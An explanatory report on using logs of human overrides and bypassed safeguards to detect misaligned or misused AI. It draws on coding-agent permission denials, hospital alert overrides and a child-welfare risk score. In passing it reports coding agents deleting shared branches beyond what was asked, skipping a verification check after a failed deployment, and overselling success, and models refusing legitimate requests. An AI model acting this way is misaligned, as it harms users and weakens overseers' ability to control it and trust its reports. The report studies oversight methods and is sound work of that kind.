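# Using records of human overrides and bypassed safeguards to detect misaligned or misused AI systems

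## What override and bypass records are and what they could show

An override is a person's decision to go against what an automated system recommended, warned about or did. For example, a doctor dismisses a drug warning, a safety driver takes the wheel of a self-driving car, or a programmer refuses to let an AI agent run a command. Software often logs overrides, and the logs might help detect misaligned deployment and misuse. Misaligned deployment is when an AI system in real use acts against the intent of its users or developers, or against its stated rules. Misuse is when a person uses an AI system for a harmful or forbidden purpose.

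### One refused command

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's machine. By default it asks before acting, through a request called a permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched their names against a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Suppose a developer in that position reads the command at the prompt and chooses No. This is a denial, which occurs when a person, or an automatic classifier standing in for one, refuses to let an agent carry out a proposed action.

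A full record of that moment would hold the time, the safeguard (any check that warns about, blocks or asks for approval of an action), the command the agent proposed, the developer's decision, the reason for it and what happened afterwards. Claude Code's log has some of this. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, an organisation that exports the log gets an entry with a timestamp, the name of the tool (here Bash, the command line), the word "reject" and a code that shows whether the user chose No, the user closed the prompt or a rule decided automatically. The text of the command appears only if a further setting is on. If tracing is on too, the log includes how long the prompt waited for an answer, which is a rough clue to whether anybody read it. The documentation lists no field for the developer's reason. A rejected command also produces no result entry, so an analyst has to infer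 the outcome from what the agent tried next.

With the default settings, the entry amounts to "at 14:32 a user refused a Bash command". In versions before 2.1.216, it might not record a user's refusal at all, because the software gave the same code to certain technical failures, such as an invalid reply from a connected program.

### Who disagrees with whom

A denial is only one sort of override, and the sorts differ in what they could reveal.

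| What happens | Who disagrees with whom | What it may reveal | A competing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person proceeds past a warning | Person against safeguard | Misuse | The warning was irrelevant |
| A person denies an action, interrupts or takes over | Person against AI | Misalignment | The person misread the action |
| A user tries again after a refusal | User against AI | Misuse | The model turned down a legitimate request |
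| A user appeals against a block or ban | User against the provider | A faulty safeguard | The user broke the rules and is trying their luck |
| An administrator switches a check off | Organisation against safeguard | Misuse, or a gap in which misalignment goes unseen | The check interrupted people too often |

A refusal here is the AI model's own decision not to do what the user asked, while a denial stops the agent. An appeal is a request to review a decision, and the overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed.

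A record of a person holding the AI back is usually a reason to suspect the AI, while a record of a person pushing past a restraint on their own conduct is usually a reason to suspect the person. But a user who rephrases a harmless medical question four times may have found a model that refuses questions its developer wants it to answer, which is a form of misalignment. And a developer who denies an agent's strange command may have uncovered misuse by someone else, if an attacker planted instructions in a web page the agent had read.

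The last row of the table describes a bypass, an override in which someone skips a safeguard or switches it off. Individual users can do this as well as administrators. Claude Code, for example, has an option that disables every permission prompt. A bypass is itself worth logging, and Claude Code logs changes of permission mode. But a bypass also reduces the other evidence that can be recorded. Users can't deny an action at a prompt that never appears, so a month without denials after a bypass doesn't show that the agent behaved well.

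Agents can skip checks too. In another incident from Anthropic's log, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried it with a flag that skips verification. This is misbehaviour by the agent rather than an override, because no person made the decision. A log of human overrides will not record it unless somebody stops the agent.

### Four explanations for the same entry

Any override has four possible explanations: the safeguard is wrong, the person is wrong, the AI is misbehaving, or the person is misusing the AI. Each could explain the refused deletion, and the log entry would be identical in all four cases. The prompt may have displayed a garbled version of a harmless command. The developer may have misread the command and blocked what they had asked for. The agent may have been about to destroy colleagues' work. Or the developer may be secretly copying data out of the company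 and have refused the deletion because the data is hidden in one of those branches.

People may also stop an agent because they have changed their minds, even when it is doing exactly what they wanted ten minutes earlier. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 logged sessions with coding agents, classes some users as "mind changers" who redirect the work halfway through. They accounted for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others.

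An analyst needs a test to pick out the cases where the AI is at fault. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer as a human user would, gives a usable one. An action is aligned if it serves the user's instruction and not some other directive, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as a step towards the task. Otherwise it is misaligned. A clumsy or unsuccessful action can still be aligned, which matters because people presumably deny clumsy commands too.

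An agent can take misaligned actions in this sense without malicious intent. Anthropic distinguishes an agent that is overeager, an agent that honestly misjudges what its action will affect, an agent hijacked by planted instructions, and a model pursuing a goal of its own. The company wrote that it did not see the last of these in practice. If that is right, most of the misaligned actions that denials could catch today come from overreach and misunderstanding, and the branch deletion is a typical case.

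The person's behavior is often the hardest part of an override record to interpret. One reason is approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many prompts or alerts stop paying attention and approve or dismiss them without reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes using override data to study this fatigue, by tracking how acceptance rates shift as users tire. An analyst who wants to measure the agent with the same data has to separate the effects of fatigue from those of the agent's behavior.

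Organisations also distort the record. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) gives the example of Polish job centres, which between 2014 and 2019 used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes for fear of scrutiny from above. A low override rate in such an office may reflect pressure from managers rather than advisers' agreement with the algorithm.

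Some systems, including hospital alerts, require people to explain an override by picking a reason code from a fixed menu. The code narrows down the possible reasons only if the menu includes the true one and the person chooses honestly, and few people will report their own misuse.

### How much one override is worth

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer gathers cues until they warrant stepping in. Two numbers describe how well a signal works: how often it appears when something is wrong, and how often it appears when nothing is. The value of the signal also depends on the base rate, which is how common the event is before anyone has seen a signal. Bayes' rule combines the three. With M for a session that contains a misaligned action and O for a session with an override, it reads:

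P(M given O) = P(O given M) × P(M) ÷ [P(O given M) × P(M) + P(O given not M) × P(not M)]

In an invented example, one session in 10,000 contains a misaligned action, and people override something in 40% of those sessions and 3% of the rest. In a million sessions, 100 would contain a misaligned action, and 40 of those would have an override. Of the other 999,900 sessions, 29,997 would have an override. A reviewer who opened all 30,037 sessions with an override would find 40 with a misaligned action, or about 1 in 750.

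An override is useful for deciding which sessions to review, but it is a poor basis for accusing anyone, since the accusation would be wrong 749 times out of 750. The flagged sessions include 40 bad ones, while the same number picked at random would include about three, so an override improves the odds roughly thirteenfold (40% divided by 3%). At five minutes a session, a reviewer spends about 63 hours on each case found, compared with more than 800 hours under random review. The other 60 of the 100 bad sessions contain no override, so reviewing only flagged sessions will miss them.

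The result depends heavily on how rare the signal is in ordinary use. Baumann and colleagues found that users of Claude Code interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its output, by correcting it or reporting a failure, in 45.7%. Suppose an analyst counted all such pushback as an override, and that it appeared in 46% of ordinary sessions and 90% of bad ones. The signal would miss few bad sessions, but only about 1 flagged session in 5,100 would be a true case, which is hardly better than reading sessions at random. Stopping the agent is a more useful signal than pushback, provided that people do it sparingly.

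A second signal helps if it is independent of the first. Another sign with the same 40% and 3% rates would raise the figure from 1 in 750 to about 1 in 57. But independence is hard to achieve. An irritable developer will deny more commands and also file more complaints, so treating these as separate evidence would count the same bad mood twice.

### Counts need a denominator

Suppose a company logs 200 denials in March and 400 in April. The agent may have become worse, the number of users may have doubled, or somebody may have changed a setting so that commands that used to run automatically now require approval. To tell these explanations apart, the company needs the denominator, which is how many times an override could have happened.

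Counting the commands a person actually reviewed, which form the denominator, can be difficult. When a Claude Code user approves a command and tells the agent not to ask again, the interactive version logs that choice as the user's and attributes later matching commands to configuration. Those later commands don't belong in the denominator because nobody reviewed them. According to Anthropic's documentation, non-interactive sessions label the later matches as the user's too, and do the same when a standing rule forbids a command. A single decision to forbid a command can therefore appear as hundreds of human rejections.

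Shares of a total can also mislead. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions with coding agents, some of them from an early release of SWE-chat. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of misalignment per user message fell, while violations of developers' explicit constraints grew as a share of all misalignment found. Because the overall rate fell, agents may still have broken fewer constraints per message, so the rising share alone doesn't show that violations became more common.

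Even an accurate override rate needs interpretation. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS observes that this agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises the question of whether the officers were exercising their own judgement.

### Events that nobody noticed

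An override requires a person to notice something and act on it. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to estimate how often that happens in ordinary chat. They had an AI model annotate 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it marked 62,557 as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12%, the failure was plainly visible, and a monitor that relied on complaints or corrections would have caught it. The remaining 9% were mixed.

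Anyone applying the figure to agents should discount it, because most of the conversations consisted of a single message and its answer, which left the user no later turn to complain in. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also put 2,000 of the old requests to four newer models and found far fewer failures. Most were again invisible, but these were all single-message exchanges, so they provide little evidence of what users notice. The failures were also mainly wrong answers and missed goals. The study excluded conversations tagged as adversarial, so it provides almost no evidence about misuse.

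Override records can miss misuse, because a person who wants an agent to do harm has nothing to override when it complies. They approve every prompt, so their log looks like a satisfied user's.

The records also miss some problems more often than others. Tang and colleagues note that developers tend to protest in writing when an agent ignores an instruction or exceeds its task, but may silently fix a small bug in the editor. False reports of success are even harder to catch, because they remove the user's reason to check. Researchers can use other methods to look for these reports directly. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce that found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

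It is possible to measure how much people miss, but it takes extra work. Airport security software inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and records whether the screener spots them. The EDPS suggests using the same technique with people who oversee automated decisions. Because the number of planted cases is known, a team can use them to estimate the figure that the invented example set at 40%. Random review could also provide an estimate, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a team would have to read a million sessions to see 100 real cases.

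### Whether anyone has tested the idea

In an end-to-end test, researchers would take sessions from a deployed AI system and determine which ones contained misalignment or misuse, without looking at the overrides. They would then count how many of those sessions the overrides flagged, and how many others were flagged by mistake. No published study appears to have done this.

Tang and colleagues come closest. They used a language model to search their sessions for breakdowns between developer and agent. A second pass discarded claims that the conversation did not support, which cut 29,896 candidates to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. Developers' objections can therefore be used to find many real cases of misalignment, at least when a model reads the whole conversation around them. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse,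 such as an agent finalising a release without confirmation or rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. The model agreed with the experts less often on severity (64%) than on any other label, so the count of 11 is uncertain.

The study cannot measure how many misaligned actions developers missed, because it counts something as misalignment only if the developer pushed back. The reviewers checked 30 sessions for overlooked episodes and found few, but they too were looking for episodes with an objection in the log.

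Anthropic has used denials to help test another safeguard, its automatic classifier. It ran the classifier on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had denied or somebody had flagged afterwards. The test set doesn't show how many such actions employees approved and nobody flagged later.

The evidence therefore has to come from separate settings, each of which covers only part of the test. Hospitals record reasons for overrides, child-welfare workers have worked with risk scores that were known to be wrong, and online platforms count successful appeals. Coding agents log millions of denials but don't establish which were justified. How far a finding about doctors or drivers applies to people supervising a language model depends on what those people could see, how often they were asked to decide, and how hard it was to refuse.

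## Hospital alerts: override rates, reasons and comments

Prescribing software in hospitals and clinics warns clinicians about risky orders and logs what they do next. Most of the warnings come from fixed rules rather than AI models. But when a rule fires in cases its designers meant to exclude, a deployed system is acting against their intent, and override records might expose this kind of fault. The records might also reveal dangerous prescribing, which is the closest parallel to misuse here, although a doctor who prescribes dangerously has probably made a mistake rather than set out to do harm.

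### What the log keeps

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied alerts in 36 primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a doctor ordered a drug, the software checked it against the patient's current medication list, using about 5,000 rules on drugs that interact badly. If the combination could kill, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before going ahead. If it might cause a milder problem, the software displayed a note that the doctor could ignore. Combinations between these extremes, which were likely to cause serious injury, triggered an alert that interrupted the order and made the doctor choose between cancelling and overriding.

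To override an alert, the doctor had to pick one of five reason codes. Two were promises, either to monitor the patient or to adjust the dose. Two others were justifications, either that the patient had already taken both drugs together without trouble or that there was no suitable alternative. The fifth was "other", and doctors who picked it were supposed to type an explanation.

The researchers could download the patient's identity, both drugs, the date, the practice, the prescriber's age, sex and experience, and the reason for the override. Unlike Claude Code's default log, the download includes both the proposed action and a reason for the decision. It did not include the outcome, so someone has to read the patient's chart to learn whether anyone ran the promised blood test or whether the patient came to harm.

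### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. In one of those studies, prescribers in outpatient practices overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 52.6%. Slight and colleagues found a rate of 60.2% in a system whose managers had already removed many unimportant warnings.

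Rates like these could mean that clinicians are careless or that the alerts are useless. To find out which, researchers ask pharmacists and physicians to judge a sample of overrides. The reviewers write criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and their own experience, and then go through the charts. They tend to agree. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97.

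The share of overrides that reviewers judge appropriate varies widely. In the outpatient study, reviewers judged about half of a sample of 600 overrides appropriate, but the share ranged from 12% for kidney warnings to 92% for allergy warnings. Slight and colleagues judged 338 of 496 overrides appropriate (68.2%). They took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the figure describes heavy overriders, not typical prescribers. Among the 158 overrides judged inappropriate, the most common danger was a sharp fall in blood pressure.

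Two studies of intensive care in the same hospital, both in the review by Poly and colleagues, suggest that an override rate can rise without behavior getting worse. Between the two studies, the hospital replaced its own software, whose alerts it had tailored over the years, with a commercial product.

| Type of alert | Overridden, 2009–2011 | Of those, appropriate | Overridden, 2016–2017 | Of those, appropriate |
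|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46.3% | 94.0% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3% | 84.0% | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| Risk to older patients | 87.1% | 57.0% | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% | 27.0% | 97.1% | 87.5% |

Clinicians overrode more kidney alerts in the later period, but a much larger share of those overrides was justified because the new software produced many insignificant warnings about routine potassium and magnesium orders. An analyst who saw only the log could have mistaken the increase for growing recklessness. Clinicians almost stopped overriding alerts about older patients, but most of the overrides that remained were unjustified. The finding about older patients comes from only 21 overrides, and the later study reviewed only selected alerts of each type, so the percentages are rough. They still show that an analyst can't infer the share of justified overrides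 from the override rate.

Frequent overriding can be a sign that a safeguard is useless. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) chose 20 medications whose alerts physicians often overrode, and reviewers examined 382 cases, including some in which the physician had not overridden the alert. They found only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers picked these medications because they expected the alerts to be irrelevant, and they had no comparison group of rarely overridden alerts, so the result can't show how well the override rate separates good alerts from bad.

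### Harm after an override

Poly and colleagues report that in the later intensive-care study, 16.5 adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) followed every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 for every 100 appropriate ones. The gap was largest for kidney alerts (30.8 versus 0) and smallest for dose alerts (17.6 versus 11.1). A separate study of dose alerts found rates of 5.0 and 1.3. Reviewers in the intensive-care study classed 52 of its 56 events as possible rather than definite effects of the drug, and the study can't prove that the overrides caused them. But the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were.

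So some overrides are a real warning of harm. But two pharmacists had to review patients' charts to separate appropriate from inappropriate overrides, judging each case on facts such as the patient's heart tracing, past reactions and medicines taken at home. The log alone is hard to use as an alarm because the two kinds of override can look identical in it, down to the same reason code.

When clinicians override most alerts, an override by itself is almost no evidence that an order was dangerous. Clinicians in the later study overrode 88.5% of alerts. By Bayes' rule, even if they overrode every alert on a dangerous order, learning of an override would multiply the probability of danger by only 1 ÷ 0.885, or 1.13. If 5% of the orders that set off an alert were dangerous, at most 5.65% of the overridden orders would be. Overrides were far more informative in the invented example of a coding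 agent because people rarely made them in ordinary sessions.

### Reason codes and empty explanations

A reason code could make up for this if it were reliable. Slight and colleagues checked the codes against the charts. Among the appropriate overrides, 121 had the code "will monitor as recommended", but the doctor ordered the test in time in only 43 of them (35.5%). The deadlines were not especially tight, ranging from three days for methotrexate to twelve weeks for lithium. Doctors who promised to adjust the dose followed through more often (21 of 35), either by changing the dose or by monitoring as needed. Many of the others may have intended to do what they selected and then forgotten.

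In 80 overrides, the doctor chose "other" and typed nothing, but the reviewer found a likely reason in the notes for 70 of them. An analyst who treated a blank field as a sign of carelessness would have been wrong about most of these overrides.

Reason menus also affect what people can report. None of the five codes in the primary-care system meant "this alert is wrong". *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) examined the reasons available for overriding interaction alerts and found that many described the alert as inaccurate. Others passed responsibility to a colleague, although colleagues often can't see the override reasons. A menu option for inaccurate alerts lets clinicians report a faulty safeguard directly, provided they don't choose it just because it is quick.

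With more recent menus, users still often choose override reasons that promise later action. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined a blood-pressure alert for patients with chronic kidney disease, which users overrode in 742 of 1,243 firings. The most common reasons were that the user would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Users enter these reasons before acting on them, so the entry can't show whether they followed through.

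The records can be much worse in a large, busy system. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where clinicians overrode 4,231,743 of 4,446,730 alerts (95.2%). The recorded choice was "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of the overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, so 81% of the overrides had an entry that doesn't explain why the clinician overrode the alert.

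Clinicians typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases. Of those 13,461 comments, 68% were nonsense, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh". The volume of alerts probably explains much of this. Orders for hospital inpatients generated 323 alerts per 100 medications, and some came from routine work. For example, a doctor who made up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several duplicate-drug warnings. People who must dismiss about three alerts per prescription are unlikely to write careful explanations, just as developers tire of permission prompts.

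Although the overrides were poorly documented, two reviewers judged 244 of the 307 they examined (79%) appropriate. This is not an estimate for the hospitals as a whole, because the reviewers took similar numbers from most types of alert, while duplicate-drug warnings accounted for almost 80% of the total. The results were worst for new drug allergies, where the reviewers approved only 16 of 37 overrides. Nobody could have found these problems from the log, because it was full of nonsense text.

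### The "Cranky comments" study

Override comments can be very useful when clinicians write real ones. At Partners HealthCare, the hospital group that ran the practices in the primary-care study, a student researcher noticed that some override comments sounded furious. Colleagues investigated a sample of the alert rules that prompted them and found some were broken. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019), a paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, tested whether the same approach would work systematically.

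The researchers studied the hospital group's "best practice advisories", which are alerts that recommend a test, a drug or an entry in the chart. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 advisory rules produced at least one alert. Of these, 120 had at least ten typed comments each, 36,369 in total. For each of these 120 rules, a researcher read up to 50 randomly chosen comments and compared them with the patient's chart, the underlying data and the rule's logic.

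A rule counted as broken if it fired at least once contrary to its stated logic. It counted as improvable if it followed its logic but the logic left out an important fact in the chart. After a second researcher checked the verdicts, 62 rules counted as broken, 13 as improvable and 45 as sound.

The team used the comments to find 75 faulty rules, which is 62.5% of those it examined and 26.6% of all the rules in use. The real number is probably higher, because nobody investigated the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. However, a rule counted as broken if it fired wrongly even once, so some of the 62 may have worked properly nearly all the time.

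Few hospitals can check thousands of comments against charts, so Aaron and colleagues also tried three ways of putting the most suspicious rules at the top of a list:

- **Comment frequency:** the number of comments divided by the number of times the rule fired.
- **Angry words:** the share of a rule's comments that contained something from a list of irritated words, phrases and punctuation.
- **Trained classifier:** the share of comments that a naive Bayes classifier picked out as worth investigating. This is a simple program that learns from labelled examples which words make a category more likely. A researcher labelled ten comments per rule to train it.

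They measured each ranking in two ways. Precision at 20 is the number of faulty rules among the first 20, which matters to a team with time to investigate only 20 rules. Because 75 of the 120 rules were faulty, a random order would put about 12 or 13 of them in the first 20.

The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), covers the whole list. It is the probability that the ranking places a randomly chosen faulty rule above a randomly chosen sound one, with a tie counting as half. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1. Here there were 75 × 45 = 3,375 possible pairs, so the published statistics can be converted into a number of correctly ordered pairs.

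| Ranking | Faulty rules in the first 20 | Pairs in the right order | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment frequency | 8 | 1,643 of 3,375 | 0.487 |
| Angry words | 16 | 2,439 of 3,375 | 0.723 |
| Trained classifier | 17 | 2,492 of 3,375 | 0.738 |

Comment frequency was useless for finding faulty rules. Ranking rules by it gave an AUC no better than chance, and the top 20 included fewer faulty rules than a random draw would. Clinicians comment for many reasons, including to document ordinary medical decisions, so a rule that works as intended can still get many comments. The content of the comments was far more informative. A crude word list did nearly as well as the classifier, which needed about 1,200 hand-labelled comments to find one more faulty rule in the top 20.

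These scores may be too high, because the team built and adjusted its word list on comments from the same hospital group and did not test it on comments from elsewhere. The evaluation is also partly circular, as Aaron and colleagues acknowledge. They investigated a rule's behavior when a comment suggested a problem, so a rule that misfired without prompting a useful comment would count as sound. The scores therefore partly reflect how well the rankings predicted which rules would be investigated.

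### From a complaint to a repair

One of the broken rules concerned digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low. The alert was meant to appear when the patient's potassium was below 3.0 or had not been tested in the last 90 days. Clinicians kept overriding it, and one wrote, "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3."

After reading the comment, the researchers checked the chart and then the rule's logic, where they found the fault. Laboratories sometimes enter a word in the results field instead of a number. For example, they enter "hemolyzed" when the blood cells in a sample have burst. Any such word triggered the rule, so one spoiled sample could set off the alert even when the patient had a normal potassium result on file.

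The hospital group changed the logic so that only a numeric result below 3.0 triggered the alert, and alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new condition, as the paper describes it, no longer seems to cover patients without a recent test. But the comment had identified a real fault. Without it, the override log would have been equally consistent with doctors ignoring a serious warning about a dangerous drug.

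Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients who were already taking one called carvedilol. The software classed carvedilol as an "alpha/beta blocker", and the rule didn't include that class. Comments on this rule included "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". A third rule called for blood tests in patients on cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, even when they were only using it as eye drops. The rule worked as written, but it didn't account for how the patient took the drug. The team corrected it, but the number of alerts didn't drop significantly.

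Comments can also reveal faults that the usual monitoring misses. That monitoring looks for sudden changes in how often a rule fires, but a rule that has been wrong since it went live may fire at a steady rate.

### Reading comments every day

The hospital group, now called Mass General Brigham, made the method routine. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes its use there and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Every night a program collected the previous day's override comments, ran the angry-word check and emailed the results to the team that maintained the alerts. The two organisations gathered 623,270 override comments, although clinicians commented on fewer than 2% of the alerts that appeared.

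One of the organisations had an alert that warned anaesthetists if a patient had not received a beta blocker in the 24 hours before heart bypass surgery. A single override comment, in which a user wrote that the patient had "already received beta blocker", led the team to discover that carvedilol was missing from its list of beta blockers. After the team added it, the alert's firing rate fell by 97%.

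Both organisations also put smiling, neutral and frowning faces in each alert that users could click to send feedback, though few did. At Mass General Brigham, users left written feedback this way on 0.009% of alerts, compared with override comments on 1.8%. But the feedback reached the team immediately, while override comments arrived the next day.

That speed mattered when someone at one site temporarily changed an alert to fire for every adult, to take a screenshot, and the change accidentally went live. The alert was supposed to warn about a class of antidepressants that can interact with anaesthetics. Complaints came in within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the mistake within four hours, by which time the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. It now appears in about 1.5 encounters a day. The ordinary help desk also reported the problem, but later. The team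 could not use frowns without text, because it could not tell whether the user disliked the alert or the whole computer system.

Some users typed their passwords into the comment box, apparently mistaking it for a login field, so the team added a filter to keep likely passwords out of the daily email. Others left clinical messages such as "please discuss with patient", which never reached the colleagues who needed them. In a random sample drawn equally from override comments and written feedback, 19% of entries were from users reporting that the alert had fired inappropriately, 14% were from users reporting that it had gone to the wrong person, and another 22% were from users explaining why the patient was an exception.

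The Mass General Brigham team spent about an hour each working day reviewing override comments, and up to another half hour on cases that needed closer clinical review. The team included two physicians with specialist training in medical software, along with analysts and data scientists. A small hospital would struggle to provide the same time and expertise.

### Summaries by language models

Language models could read many of the comments, as OpenAI's systems now do with some user complaints. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 read 3,919 comments on eight Vanderbilt alerts and summarise the main reasons for not accepting each alert. Two physicians wrote their own summaries of the same comments. Five experts then scored all the summaries from 1 to 5, without knowing which came from the model.

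The model scored higher for completeness (3.4 against 2.7) and the same for accuracy (4.5), and the experts found no invented content. Liu and colleagues also call its summaries significantly more useful, but the scores were 4.0 and 3.9, and the p-value of .011 was just above the .01 threshold they had set. They estimated that summarising a year's comments on Vanderbilt's 195 most-commented alerts would cost $8.17. GPT-4 is now an old model, so current models could probably do better.

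A good summary may be the wrong goal when looking for faults, though. One of the model's categories, "specific medical circumstances", was accurate but gave an engineer nothing to fix. A physician, by contrast, wrote in a summary that the alert was checking the time of a blood test incorrectly. A summary of the main reasons can also easily leave out a single comment like the one about the beta blocker, which was the only clue to a broken rule. The study did not test whether anyone improved an alert after reading the summaries.

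Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, asked whether a model sorts comments as a person would. The 778 comments came from a Stanford Hospital alert that predicted when patients were about to get worse. After the alert, staff met to assess the patient and recorded their reasons and actions, so the comments were clinical notes rather than objections to the alert.

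With a plain instruction, ChatGPT's coding agreed fairly well with a human coder's on why the patient was deteriorating (kappa 0.67), but much less well on what the staff did about it (0.42). The researchers then gave ChatGPT a role and some context, and discussed its disagreements with it on a fifth of the comments. Agreement on the full set rose to 0.76 and 0.78, though that set apparently included the comments they had discussed, which may have raised the scores a little. When the researchers uploaded the comments as a spreadsheet instead of pasting them as text, kappa fell from about 0.6–0.7 to 0.2–0.4. A hospital that automated this work would need to keep checking samples by hand, because a change of file format could make the results much less reliable without anyone noticing.

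### Sudden changes and alerts that stop

Comments can't reveal an alert that has stopped working, because nobody comments on a warning that never appears. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that malfunctions were common and often lasted a long time, and that alerts that failed to fire were especially hard to detect. Causes included software upgrades, changes to the codes that identify drugs and tests, and staff accidentally disabling or editing a rule. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found that moving alerts between computing environments also caused malfunctions.

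Such a failure leaves no overrides to examine, but it changes the number of alerts, so a hospital can track the daily count for each rule and investigate sudden drops or jumps. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes earlier research in which six statistical methods for detecting such changes all identified known malfunctions in four alert systems. Finding known faults is easier than finding new ones, and a hospital would also need to know how many false alarms each method raises.

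A sudden change may come from something other than the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at Mayo Clinic hospitals between January and June 2023, excluding the standard warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of the alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

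Eight of the eleven alerts had steady numbers, and a panel of more than thirty experts could usually suggest why staff overrode them. One alert reminded doctors to verify the medicines a patient had been taking before admission. It often appeared because the doctor had opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished with it, and 99% of its 303,166 appearances led to no action. Several others existed to meet regulatory requirements. An organisation may have to keep such an alert however often staff dismiss it, so a high override rate that lasts for years doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has overlooked a fault.

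The other three alerts rose sharply during the six months. One warned staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. It jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site, and came to account for almost 10% of overrides. The expert panel didn't recognise the alert, so the team had technical staff examine it. They found no error in its logic and no software changes during the period.

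Interviews with clinical staff produced a better explanation. Around the time of the jump, Mayo Clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 and begun to require masks only around high-risk patients. The alert had been designed for infection control administrators and later extended to bedside nurses, who felt that this work was not their job. Many nurses at the site were new, and its patients and infection rules were more complicated than elsewhere. The interviews can't show how much each factor contributed.

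The jump was visible only in the counts, because the override rate was nearly the same for the three rising alerts (95.3% on average) and the eight steady ones (95.0%). The explanation came from people who knew what had changed on the wards. An analyst who saw only the numbers could easily have blamed a software update or careless nurses. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended that the alert run silently and go only to infection control administrators.

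## Child-welfare and bail decisions: overrides when the score is wrong

Researchers found broken hospital rules by following up clinicians' comments, so they couldn't tell how many faults the comments had missed. A fairer test would identify the wrong outputs without relying on the people who overrode them. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made such a test possible. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines whether staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect departed from a risk score more often when it was wrong.

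### The score and the fault

When someone calls Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, staff either "screen in" the report, which leads to an investigation, or screen it out. Since August 2016, a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped them decide. For each child, the first version estimated the risk of removal from home and the risk of another report to the hotline. It converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score on the report.

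If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Staff could still screen the report out with a supervisor's approval, which counted as an override. Lower scores came with no recommendation, so researchers have to infer from the decision whether staff went against the score.

The model used records of earlier welfare cases, jail bookings, public benefits and mental health treatment. Some of the database queries for these records wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier cases could appear to have none. *Frequently-Asked Questions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) describes a matching mistake, in which programmers had pointed some queries at the tables that hold finished records, but during a call the data was still in temporary tables.

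De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the inputs to work out the score that staff should have seen. The recalculation is imperfect because records change as a case develops. For example, investigators may identify a different adult as the perpetrator. The researchers expected such changes to affect the score less than the false zeros did.

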